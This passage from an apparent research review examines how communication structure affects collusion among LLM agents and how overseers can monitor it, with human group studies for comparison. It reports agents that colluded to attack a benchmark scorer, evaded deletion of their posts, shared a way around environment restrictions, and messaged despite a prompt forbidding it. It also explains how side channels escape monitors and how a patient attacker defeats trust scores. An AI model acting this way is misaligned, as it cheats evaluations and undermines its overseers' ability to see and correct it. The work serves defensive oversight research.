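The model also predicts that about 83% of the agents on the board would attack, compared with 92% in the record. It doesn't account for agents that stopped attacking, as 28 of 684 did while they were still running. It also can't show whether coordinators drew in some of the responders. Researchers could test this by comparing agents that arrived at the same time with similar budgets to see whether those with assignments joined sooner, but the published data doesn't identify which agents had assignments.

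In one version of Graber's model, news of each discovery reaches agents after a delay. Average delays of up to eight hours spread the rush over a longer period but left the number of attackers about the same. If that is right, a sparse communication graph that slows down news would give an overseer more time to react without making an attack much smaller. A real sparse graph might do more, since an agent in the middle could garble the news or decline to pass it on, which the model doesn't include.

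### When the coordinators' runs ended

Wijk and colleagues identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack. All eleven had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity on the board then fell sharply. Losing the coordinators may have caused the drop, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

But 246 of the 1,206 agents in Graber's data stopped within the same 15 minutes, at about 01:15 that morning. The investigators think an outside process probably ended these runs, so the board lost many ordinary members along with its coordinators. The attack had also produced nothing useful about the scorer, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. We would need a similar board that lost only its coordinators, or one that lost as many agents but kept its coordinators, to separate these causes.

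Removing the coordinators alone might not have been enough. Unlike the outer agents in a star network that has lost its hub, any two agents on the board could still communicate after every coordinator had gone. The notes and files also remained for a successor to use, as the founder's notes had helped the main coordinator.

### An earlier board on a public wiki

A separate group of OpenAI agents had followed a similar process more slowly. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts, most of them on a little-used German wiki, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were answering timed questions that required web searches, and they were not supposed to be able to post anything.

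The agents' first successful posts on the wiki, on 24 May, were lists of useful links. Activity jumped 23 days later, on 16 June, and agents began to message each other directly, ask for answers and pool their results. On the July board, agents began with a request for help and were replying to each other within hours.

Agents also adapted to attempts to remove their posts. One noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ". On 20 June, an agent posted a way around one of the restrictions on its environment, and 14 minutes later another reported using it successfully.

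Agent activity almost stopped on 22 June, the day after the first visits to the wiki from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. The investigators think OpenAI probably intervened. The investigators could see only the agents' posts, not their reasoning, so they can't say whether a few coordinators led the group or why it started using direct messages when it did.

The wiki case makes it less likely that the July board depended on something specific to ExploitGym, but it doesn't show whether agents from other companies would do the same.

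### Testing the first step offline

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested this with a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran 70 agents in separate environments on an offline network. Half of the agents couldn't finish their task because they lacked a decryption key, which a note said had gone to another agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a message board, but nobody told the agents to use it or forbade them to.

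Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 asked for it on the board, the earliest 62 seconds after the first agent started. All 35 read other agents' posts. In the control condition, the same line of the file listed a read-only copy of some data instead of the board. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it.

One line naming a board was enough to start coordination among agents that needed help. The 11 agents could read one another's requests, so they weren't independent cases, but the difference from zero is still hard to attribute to chance.

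| Condition | Agents without a key that posted |
| :- | :- |
| Configuration lists the board | 11 of 35 |
| Configuration lists a read-only copy of data | 0 of 35 |
| Configuration lists the board, prompt forbids messaging | 39 of 50 |

The rule against messaging did not stop agents from messaging. We can't conclude that it encouraged them to post, because the run with the rule also had more agents and an extra sentence about scoring.

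The agents never got what they asked for. Across the runs, none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so it connected agents that needed help only to others that also needed it. This fits what happened in July, when agents with impossible tasks dominated the discussion. A shared board connects every agent on the communication graph, but in practice it may connect mainly those with a reason to look at it.

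Wang and colleagues reproduced only the decision to use an unassigned channel. They didn't test whether coordinators would emerge or whether the group would attack anyone.

### Swarms that had permission

Large groups of agents also coordinate when people ask them to. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a research area, relevant papers and computing tools, and told them to make correct and useful progress. People set the scope, and a fresh agent reviewed every result. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the output they had checked, but they estimated that reviewing all of it would take months.

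They also describe two larger projects. An Anthropic model coordinated about sixty subagents to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function. At OpenAI, about ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The OpenAI project had about eight times as many agents as the July board, so the number of agents alone is unlikely to explain the misconduct.

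The sanctioned groups differed from the July agents in too many ways to attribute the difference in their behavior to communication structure. The sanctioned groups had permission to work together, and a research agent that couldn't solve one problem could still make progress on another, while an ExploitGym agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating. Researchers could separate the effects of these differences by giving agents the same impossible tasks with and without an approved channel, and with and without the option of reporting that a task can't be done.

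## What studies of human groups add

Nobody can rerun the week of the July message board with a different communication graph, but psychologists have varied the graph in experiments on people since the late 1940s. They separated the members of small groups with partitions, decided who could pass notes to whom, and watched how the groups organised themselves. Later researchers tested cooperation across networks and reconstructed how some real conspirators communicated.

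### Five people passing notes

The psychologist Alex Bavelas asked whether one communication pattern might work better than others when all of them allowed a group to complete its task. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, tested this on 100 MIT undergraduates in groups of five. The students sat around a circular table, separated by partitions, and passed written cards through the slots Leavitt had left open.

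Each member had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. A trial ended when every member had switched on a light to give an answer, and each group did 15 trials.

Leavitt ran five groups on each of four graphs: a ring, a two-way chain, a star and a Y, which is a four-person star with a fifth person attached to one of the leaves. He called the star a "wheel", but it has no rim, unlike the wheel in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Each group needs at least eight messages, four to bring the information to one person and four to send the answer back out. Leavitt calculated that the ring could be the fastest, because its members can swap information simultaneously and finish in three steps if they send 14 messages.

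| Average per group | Ring | Chain | Y | Star |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fastest correct trial (seconds) | 50 | 53 | 35 | 32 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors, all 15 trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors, last eight trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Errors never corrected | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Enjoyment of own job (0–100) | 66 | 62 | 58 | 47 |

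The ring groups didn't come close to their theoretical speed because they never found a consistent system. Their members mostly kept sending messages until they received an answer or could work one out. All five star groups settled on a system, usually by the fourth or fifth trial, in which the leaves sent their information to the hub and the hub sent back the answer. Times varied too much for Leavitt to rank the graphs by typical speed, but on the last trial the slowest star group with a correct answer took 46 seconds and the fastest ring group took 50.

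When Leavitt asked who had led the group, 23 of the 25 people in star networks named the hub and the other two named nobody. About half of the people in rings named a leader, and their choices were spread across all five positions. The hubs owed their leadership to their position in the network. They rated their enjoyment of the job at 97 out of 100 on average, while the averages for the four leaf positions ranged from 20 to 43.

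Leavitt thought centrality explained most of these differences. Bavelas measured a member's centrality by adding up every member's distances to all the others, then dividing by the sum of that member's own distances. In a five-person star the total is 32. The hub's own distances add up to 4 and a leaf's to 7, so the hub scores 8 and a leaf about 4.6. Everyone in a five-person ring scores 5. The wider the gap between the most central member and the rest, the more readily groups agreed on a leader and the less the outer members enjoyed themselves.

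### When the hub misunderstands

Leavitt's five star groups made 49 errors, and one group made 34 of them. Some members of Leavitt's groups had found that they could write down the one symbol missing from their card instead of the five on it. The hub of this group didn't realize this, mistook the incoming symbols for answers and passed them to everyone else. The confusion lasted a few trials. LLM researchers produce the same kind of error cascade by replacing a hub's message, but here it happened by accident.

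Leavitt's error counts mix original mistakes with copies of them. Each wrong symbol is missing from exactly one of the five cards, so only one person can tell from their own card that it is wrong. If a hub with the symbol on its card sends it out as the answer, one leaf can object, but the other three have no reason to doubt it. The records can then show four errors, one from the hub and three from the leaves that accepted its answer, even though only the hub made an original mistake.

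Ring members were better at catching such mistakes than chain members. They corrected 61% of their errors, compared with 37% in the chain, and sent nearly five times as many messages pointing out that an answer was impossible. Leavitt writes that the ring corrected a larger share than any other graph, although his figures give 78% for the star, probably because of the group with the confused hub. But ring members also made many more errors, so they left about as many uncorrected as chain members did.

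He suggested that people with only one contact accepted whatever answer came back because they came to see themselves as subordinates who send in their information and wait. Those who heard from two neighbours could compare what they were told. Part of this explanation is psychological, but a member with only one contact has nobody else to ask, regardless of how it sees its role.

A hub can also keep good ideas from spreading. In two ring groups, someone discovered the missing-symbol shortcut, and all five members of each group adopted it. In the other graphs, at least one person used the shortcut in 12 groups, but everyone used it in only two of them. One member of a star group proposed the shortcut and was ordered not to use it. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance.

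### Harder tasks and unclear words

*The effects of changes in patterns of communication* (Cohen, 1959) reviews experiments with harder tasks than finding a common symbol, which is easy once one person has all the information. In one, Marvin Shaw found that rings solved arithmetic problems faster than stars, the opposite of Leavitt's result. To test whether the task explained the difference, Shaw gave half of his groups the symbol problem and half the arithmetic. The results supported his explanation that stars do better on simple tasks and rings on complex ones. This is probably because the person at the hub can easily compare a few symbols but slows the group down when they have to do most of the arithmetic.

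Ambiguity caused a different problem in an experiment by Sidney Smith. Groups had to find which coloured marble all their members had. After 15 trials, Smith replaced the plain marbles with mottled ones that were hard to describe, so members had to work out whether two descriptions meant the same marble. By the last five trials, ring groups made no more errors than they had with plain marbles, but star groups were still making many.

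Lee Christie, Duncan Luce and Josiah Macy later ran a similar task and told some of the star groups about their errors after each trial. Those groups slowly improved, while star groups without this feedback did not. Star groups may therefore do poorly on ambiguous tasks partly because their members don't find out when they have misunderstood each other. An overseer could tell them without adding any communication links between them.

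The communication network matters less when people have little need to talk. George Heise and George Miller had three-person groups communicate over noisy intercom lines. More noise widened the differences between networks when members had to piece together a list of words from fragments. No network was consistently better when members made words out of the letters of a longer word, which each person could do alone.

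Having more information can also make up for a less central position. In another of Shaw's experiments, giving a member more of the facts at the start had much the same effect as making that member more central. The agent that controlled the supplies in *Colosseum*'s hospital task had a similar advantage.

A newer experiment, *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems*, tested whether groups could abandon a mistake. Groups tried to solve a mystery in which the early clues favoured the wrong answer and later ones favoured another. More centralised groups did better. People at the edge of the network were relatively independent of the early consensus, and the central members could learn from them and quickly spread the correct answer.

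The star helped only if messages ran both ways. A hub that only sends messages can't learn that a leaf has found the right answer. In Chataigner and colleagues' star, the hub answered first, so the leaves weren't independent of it. An overseer who wants the benefit of a star would do better to have the leaves work first and then report to the hub.

### How long it takes to get organised

Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon suspected that a restrictive graph makes it harder for a group to organise itself but not to do the task. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955) examines both effects by comparing stars, rings and fully connected groups that could exchange only coded information during each problem but could write anything between problems. According to Cohen, the star groups were the most efficient and had the least difficulty forming a stable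 organisation. The ring groups were the least efficient and had the most difficulty, and the fully connected groups were in between on both measures.

A star network largely determines who does what. Members of a fully connected group can use the same arrangement if they agree on it, whereas members of a ring have to relay information from person to person. Guetzkow and William Dill then let ring groups communicate freely between problems so that they could plan. They concluded that members had to understand the network, and that someone also had to propose a particular division of work and get the others to accept it.

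*A simulation study of one and two level hierarchical communication networks* (Shane, 1976) describes Guetzkow and Simon's conclusion that the three kinds of group could work equally fast once they had organised themselves efficiently. Shaw objected that their evidence showed only that organised groups tended to be efficient. In later experiments by Schein, organisation and efficiency were associated by the end, but efficiency came first, which casts some doubt on the claim that organisation produces it.

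Many of these experiments may have stopped too early. Shane reports that Burgess had four-person groups solve 800 problems, with rewards and penalties. The star groups reached a steady speed after 200 to 300 problems and the ring groups after 500 to 600, but their final speeds were similar. Most earlier studies had stopped after 25 to 60 problems.

Practice doesn't necessarily lead a group to create a hub. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network over several days. In the fully connected groups, members mostly kept sending messages to everyone else. The star groups worked through the central member, and groups in which each member could reach some but not all of the others seemed completely disorganised. Open channels alone therefore don't explain why coordinators appeared on the July board, where the agents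 also had far more messages than any of them could read.

People may also change the graph if they dislike their place in it. Leavitt informally tried the chain on graduate students who knew him. The student in the middle was quite content, but the two at the ends pulled down the barriers between them, in effect turning the chain into a ring, and talked aloud despite strict orders not to.

### Cooperation across networks

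In the symbol task, everyone wants the same answer. In *Communication, Coordination, and Networks*, Choi and Lee (2014) instead studied four-person groups whose members all gained from making the same choice but preferred different ones. Before choosing, members exchanged messages in a fully connected group, a star, a line or a kite, which is a triangle with a fourth person attached to one corner. The network affected how often groups coordinated and whose preference prevailed. Giving groups more time to communicate made them coordinate more often and made the benefits more equal.

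This supports the idea that restricted communication can hinder coordination, as in El Mir and colleagues' explicit Stag Hunt. But it also suggests that a sparse network may only need more time to coordinate. Agents in the Stag Hunt sent a single word before each choice, so a promise from one leaf could not reach another leaf through the hub.

When people must give something up to cooperate, the shape of the network seems to matter less. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2011), Suri and Watts had 24 people play a public-goods game in which each person's contributions benefited their neighbours. They compared five networks, from separate tight-knit groups to random connections, and found that network structure had no significant effect on average contributions.

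Suri and Watts's explanation is useful for designers because it doesn't require people to ignore their neighbours. When they added artificial players who always contributed everything or nothing, people were as likely to follow a bad example as a good one, and the generous players influenced only their direct neighbours. Cooperative people reinforce each other when they are grouped together, but so do uncooperative people. LLM agents in Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game also moved towards the choices they saw, although the network made more difference there.

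### Conspiracies that came to light

Unlike laboratory groups, price-fixers have a reason to hide their messages, because they can go to prison. *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (Baker and Faulkner, 1993) reconstructs the communication networks of three schemes in which American manufacturers fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment (switchgear, transformers and turbines).

The conspirators used decentralised networks for the switchgear and transformer schemes, which required less information, and a centralised network for the more demanding turbine scheme. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the laboratory results. Baker and Faulkner concluded that the need for concealment shaped these networks more than the need for efficiency, although complicated deals limited how far the conspirators could put secrecy first.

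Central figures were also more likely to be convicted, probably in part because more people could testify against them. This fits the secrecy model in which central members run a higher risk of capture. However, all three schemes were discovered. If some kinds of network are better at avoiding discovery, they will be underrepresented in any study of known conspiracies, and a rule for catching conspirators based on these cases may miss the most careful ones.

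In a hub-and-spoke cartel, rival firms coordinate through a supplier or retailer they all deal with and may never speak to one another. Toys "R" Us was the hub of one in the 1990s. It wanted toy makers to stop selling discount warehouse clubs the same toys it sold, but each maker was reluctant to give up those sales unless its competitors did too. The retailer passed assurances between them. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that this amounted to an agreement among the makers.

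The toy makers faced something close to a Stag Hunt, and the hub assured each of them that the others would cooperate. In a star network, an honest hub can stop the workers at the leaves from conspiring, but a dishonest one can organise them even if they never message each other. An overseer looking for forbidden contact between workers would find none, so it would have to read what the hub tells each worker about the others.

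Aven (2015), in *The Paradox of Corrupt Networks*, used emails to compare corrupt and legitimate projects at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The paradox is that corrupt colleagues need enough contact to trust one another, but each contact adds to the risk of exposure. The legitimate projects provide a baseline that the electrical-equipment study lacks. An overseer of LLM agents could likewise compare a team's messages with those of similar teams doing honest work, because a sparse or centralised pattern is suspicious only if the honest teams communicate differently.

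### Where LLM agents differ from people

Leavitt's students had trouble choosing a leader when all their positions were the same, and a ring of identical agents might have more trouble, since copies of one model are more alike than the students were. But on the July board, a larger remaining budget and a file of notes were enough to set one agent apart. Copies may be less likely to misread each other's shorthand, as the confused hub did, but they are more likely to share the same mistakes.

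Burgess's finding that rings eventually catch up with stars has little relevance to a team that starts every task with empty context windows. Such a team never gets hundreds of rounds of practice, so the early trials, in which the star had a clear advantage, are probably a better guide. Designers can avoid much of the learning by assigning roles in the agents' instructions, which somebody in Guetzkow and Dill's groups had to do. Saved notes can also pass a team's organisation on to the next set of agents.

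Agents can send messages much faster than students could write them on cards, so it may matter less that the ring used 20 messages and the star eight, although taking turns to speak slowed teams down a lot in *COOP²*. A hub model that can read hundreds of pages at once may not become a bottleneck until a task is far harder than Shaw's arithmetic. The experiments on LLM teams don't establish how much harder it would have to be.

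The finding that people at the edge of a network are dissatisfied probably applies least well to agents. Leavitt's graduate students broke the rules out of frustration, whereas the agents in July mostly had tasks they couldn't finish. In both cases, members lacked a legitimate way to do what they wanted, but an overseer of agents should pay more attention to impossible tasks than to dull ones.

Agents don't face prison, so they may have less reason than price-fixers to accept an inefficient network to keep secrets. The July agents built a board that any of them could read, which helped them find help but was poor for secrecy. An agent that expects the overseer to shut it down or retrain it if caught might take more care to hide its messages.

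Complete logs would also change who is easiest to catch. Investigators of the electrical-equipment schemes relied heavily on what participants were willing to tell them, which put people with many contacts at greater risk. With full logs, an overseer can read the messages of a colluder at the edge of the network as easily as those of one with many contacts. If the colluders use an unlogged side channel, the overseer must again rely on witnesses, and no agent on the July board is known to have come forward.

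## Tests of structural safeguards and what an overseer can see

Even with complete logs, an overseer may not have time to read every message. The communication graph affects how many messages there are to read, where to find them, and how much damage one bad agent can do. Most of the safeguards researchers have tested check or label messages without changing the graph.

### How much of the team a monitor can read

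If software records everything that enters or leaves an agent's context window, the log covers all of that agent's edges. The table gives the number of edges in the ten-agent team and the fewest logs needed to cover them all.

| Structure | Edges | Fewest logs that cover every edge |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Star | 9 | 1 (the hub's) |
| Hierarchy | 9 | 3 (the managers') |
| Chain | 9 | 5 |
| Ring | 10 | 5 |
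| Ring with links to the agent opposite | 15 | 5 |
| Fully connected group | 45 | 9 |
| Shared board | 10 | 1 (the board's) |

The star is easy to monitor because all its edges meet at the hub. In the hierarchy, the overseer should read the managers' logs before the root's, because the root's log covers only three of the nine edges.

Suppose the overseer of a fully connected group can read messages on only nine edges, which is as many as the star has and a fifth of the group's total. If the overseer picks the edges at random, the chance of reading at least one relevant message depends on what the agents are doing.

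| Event | Monitor at the star's hub | Monitor on 9 of the 45 edges |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One agent sends a false claim to all its neighbours | 100% | 89% |
| Three agents plan together, using all the links between them | 100% | 50% |
| Two agents plan together over permitted paths | 100% | 20% |
| Two agents plan together over a side channel | 0% | 0% |

Sampling works well against an error that one agent sends to everybody, because the monitor needs to read only one of the nine copies, but it works badly against a private conversation. If the monitor picked nine new edges every round, a pair that talked in ten rounds would have an 89% chance of being sampled at least once. With a fixed sample, the chance stays at 20% however long they talk. Even when the monitor reads the right message, it might not recognise the problem.

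A shared board gives the overseer one place to look, but reading it can still be expensive. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct most of what the agents wrote in July 2026 because they mainly used a single board. The AI analysis for the investigation cost about $400,000, or roughly $330 for each agent on the board.

### When two agents open a side channel

If two leaves of the star open a side channel, the actual graph has ten edges. The monitor at the hub still reads nine of them, but the two agents collude entirely over the tenth. In the fully connected group, the same two agents already share an edge, so they would open a side channel only for secrecy. It would reduce their chance of discovery from 20% to zero.

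One advantage of placing the monitor at the hub is that it sees everything each leaf could have learned over permitted paths. If a leaf uses a file name that only another leaf knew, the monitor can infer that the two have another way to communicate. In the fully connected group, the monitor leaves about seven of each agent's nine edges unread, so the file name could have arrived on any of those. This inference wouldn't catch a plan that produces no such trace, such as an agreement between two leaves to skip a tedious check.

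An overseer who finds a private side channel can also read it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents instructed to favour themselves when the team divided up its software jobs. A monitor running on the same model as the agents read the side channel and reported any joint plans on the public board. Across 40 matched pairs of runs, this audit reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.8 points to 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.7 to 6.1 points, so the audit probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

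The test doesn't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms. The researchers told the monitor to flag any private agreement about who would take which job, whether or not it affected anyone else, and that would include honest agents dividing up their work. The audit also requires knowing where the channel is, which the researchers knew because they had created it.

### The hub as a place to watch and a place to attack

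An overseer can monitor a team most easily at its hub, but a compromised agent also does the most damage there. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, an attacker at the hub converted about twice as many honest agents as an attacker in a fully connected group.

If an attacker can choose which agent to compromise, the star is more dangerous than the fully connected group unless a safeguard stops about half of the attacks from the hub. Stopping that many would lower the share of honest agents converted from 65% to 33%. This assumes that the safeguard either stops an attack completely or has no effect on it.

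If an overseer relies on the hub to report misconduct, a compromised hub can leave things out of its reports. An independent software log would still show what the hub had sent.

Logging messages doesn't stop errors from spreading, and hubs spread them quickly. When Xie and colleagues planted a false notice in the hub of a LangGraph team, most of the team had adopted it by the second message step. An overseer who read the log an hour later could see what had gone wrong but not prevent it, so a safeguard at the hub probably has to check messages before delivery.

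### Checking messages before delivery

Xie and colleagues built such a check as a layer of software between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer sends the message back to its author with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts are uncertain, and the layer can handle these in three ways:

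- The light version passes them on with a warning label.
- The hub version investigates those from agents that combine, summarise or decide on others' work, and labels the rest.
- The strict version investigates all of them.

The researchers tested the layer on one framework for each of three structures. The table covers attacks that presented a false claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified. Each cell gives the share of runs that produced a usable final product without the error, followed by the average number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per such run.

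| Team | Light | Hub | Strict |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MetaGPT (chain) | 79%, 16,000 | 88%, 23,200 | 89%, 49,600 |
| AutoGen (fully connected) | 97%, 30,000 | 93%, 30,100 | 100%, 77,800 |
| LangGraph (star) | 58%, 14,400 | 86%, 38,300 | 85%, 37,900 |

The LangGraph row is the most direct test of an independent check on a hub. Investigating the hub's uncertain claims raised the success rate from 58% to 86%, and investigating everyone's did not raise it further. The hub version had about as much overhead as the strict one, presumably because most of the uncertain claims came from agents that counted as hubs. In AutoGen, it had no more overhead than the light version, probably because few agents there counted as hubs.

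The hub check made no difference when the attacker instead disguised the false claim as an urgent security fix. All three versions of the defence layer succeeded in 77% of LangGraph runs, which is still far better than no defence, since almost every undefended run failed. The layer also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves, and it would probably do worse on claims that the knowledge base didn't cover.

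Across all three frameworks and all the attacks, the light version succeeded in 88% of runs. The strict version succeeded in 93% but used 2.7 times as many tokens. Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it succeeded in only 32%.

Xie and colleagues also tested a guard that enforces the intended graph. It checks whether each handover between agents follows a permitted edge and looks for another route if the handover doesn't. The error was absent from the final product in 76% of runs, but only 16% of runs produced a usable product without it, so much of the guard's apparent success came from interrupting the work. Enforcing the graph is also poorly suited to this problem, because a false claim can spread entirely over permitted edges.

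Detecting errors without blocking them barely helped. When the layer could not hold back or return messages, only 3% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2% with no defence. The team still used nearly five times as many tokens as an undefended team.

An earlier version of the same idea worked well on an easier problem. In a study first released in 2024, Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on a three-agent programming chain with a faulty coder. The "challenger" changed every agent's instructions to let it question the work it received. The "inspector" was an extra agent that intercepted every message and corrected any errors it found.

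| | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder instructed to make subtle mistakes | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Software corrupts the coder's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The two remedies together recovered 96% of the performance lost to a coder with faulty instructions. The challenger alone recovered most of it without adding an agent or a communication link. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones, and because agents can check a bug in code more easily than a claim about company policy.

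The inspector also turns the chain into something like a star, since every message passes through it. Only the coder was faulty in these tests, so they don't show how much damage a faulty inspector would do.

### Reducing trust in unreliable agents

An overseer can tell agents whom to believe instead of checking each message. Abedini and colleagues derived such a defence from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which an attacker has less influence if its neighbours give its messages less weight. The team's owner asks some questions to which it already knows the answers, scores each agent on the answer it gives before reading anyone else's, and attaches the score to that agent's messages. The other agents have instructions to follow high-scoring colleagues even against a majority.

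The researchers tested this on five models, with one setting for the agents' stubbornness and persuasiveness. Without the defence, the attacker converted an average of 22% of honest agents. When the owner set the scores with ten warm-up questions and then left them unchanged, the average was 7%. When all agents started with the same score and the owner updated the scores on a random fifth of the later questions, it was 12%.

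An attacker can defeat the first method by answering the warm-up questions correctly and lying afterwards. Attackers that did this converted 73% of honest agents on average, and 95% in teams running on GPT-OSS-120B, where the rate without a defence was 9%. Under the defence, the other agents had been told to trust the attacker, which gave it the kind of influence that a hub normally has.

Combining the warm-up with later updates brought the average back down to 22%, the same as with no defence. Two models did better than without the defence and three did worse. The test was severe because the attacker knew exactly which questions were the warm-up. Even so, a team that expects a patient attacker should probably avoid scores that stay fixed.

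The defence may also be least effective when the attacker is the hub of a star, which is where a star most needs protection. A leaf hears only from the hub, so it has no other neighbour to rely on when the hub's score falls. It might respond to a low score by keeping its own answer, which would protect it. The published results don't show how well the defence works against an attacker at the hub, because they average that case with attackers at a leaf and in a fully connected group.

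### Second paths and limits on powerful roles

Designers can also give agents a second way to check what the hub tells them, the simplest being a trusted record rather than another agent. Nakamura and colleagues tested this in the meeting-scheduling task, where colluders falsely claimed that one member was unavailable. Honest agents came to believe the claim in 8 of 40 cases without the record, and in none of 40 when every agent's context included that member's true calendar, which nobody could alter. The colluders sent about as many false messages as before, so the improvement came from the record.

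With 40 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers also gave the agents the record directly. An agent that had to decide to look it up might not do so, particularly if it had no reason to doubt the claim.

Another option is to add a second or third hub. Suppose every leaf in the ten-agent team exchanges messages with every hub, but the hubs don't message each other and neither do the leaves. The table uses the same attacker and weights as the earlier Friedkin–Johnsen example. The last two columns give the honest agents' average belief in the false claim, from 0 to 1.

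| Structure | Edges | Logs that cover every edge | Belief if a hub attacks | Belief if a leaf attacks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One hub | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Two hubs | 16 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Three hubs | 21 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Fully connected group | 45 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Adding a second hub reduces the belief that a hub attacker creates by more than a quarter, and the overseer needs to read only one more log. If the two hubs disagree, a leaf can tell that something is wrong but not which hub to believe. With three hubs, a leaf can follow the majority, and the team meets Dolev's condition for reaching agreement despite one liar.

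The extra hubs have drawbacks. An honest mistake spreads more easily, since λ rises from 3 with one hub to 4 with two and about 4.6 with three. Two colluding leaves also have more hubs that might carry their messages. And if all the hubs are copies of one LLM, they may agree because they make the same mistake. These figures come from a mathematical model, and testing them would require an experiment that compares one, two and three hubs on the same task, with attackers in both hub and leaf positions.

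Nakamura and colleagues recommend keeping communication paths that let agents cross-check one another. They also recommend stricter limits or independent checks on powerful agents, such as the one that controlled the hospital's supplies. They tested neither proposal. Limits on powerful agents would have to cover what they can do as well as whom they can message.

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey related proposals, including giving some agents the authority to check others, dividing shared memory so that agents can't read all of it, and watching the communication graph for unusual patterns of spread. They suggest that such measures may last longer than prompt filtering, but they report no tests of their own. Dividing a shared board would limit how far a false post could travel, but it would also hide useful facts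 from some agents and give the overseer several boards to read.

### Finding the fault afterwards

Knowing the graph might also help an overseer work out what went wrong. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues gave an LLM judge the logs of failed teams and asked it which of 14 kinds of failure had occurred, such as withholding information, ignoring a colleague's input or leaving the result unchecked. Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not test whether the judge could identify the agent responsible.

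The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, weights the 14 kinds of failure equally, and has a maximum of 1. Information about the graph raised a small model's score from 0.173 to 0.350 on 851 logs. A larger model improved only from 0.372 to 0.399, perhaps because it could already work out much of the structure from the log.

Besides the shape of the graph, the judge received a description of how teams with that structure tend to fail and how often each kind of failure had occurred in earlier logs. In the 851 logs, each structure came from a single framework. All the teams with a shared message pool used MetaGPT, for example, so telling the judge that a team had a shared pool also told it how MetaGPT tends to fail. On a second set of logs, with planted faults and a wider mix of frameworks and structures, the gain was much smaller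 for the small model (0.304 to 0.321) and similar for the larger one (0.320 to 0.356).

An overseer who doesn't know a team's structure can often recover it from the logs. Liu and colleagues' software chose the right one of four broad types for 94% of 851 logs. When the researchers built all four types in the same framework, so that the log format couldn't reveal the type, the software was right 76% of the time. It did best on teams with a central agent (89%) and worst on those with a shared message pool (57%), probably because reading from a pool leaves less trace than sending a message. A shared pool may therefore be hard to recognise from the agents' logs alone, even though the pool itself may be easy to find and copy.

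An overseer with complete, timestamped logs can find the agent responsible for a false claim by looking for the first message that contains it, whatever the graph. Xie and colleagues' record of claims could support this search, although their tests measured how well the layer protected teams during a run. The graph matters more when the logs are incomplete. In a star, the hub's log shows which leaf sent the claim first. A monitor that reads a fifth of the edges in a fully connected group has an 11% chance of missing every copy the source sends in the first round, and might then blame an agent that only repeated the claim.
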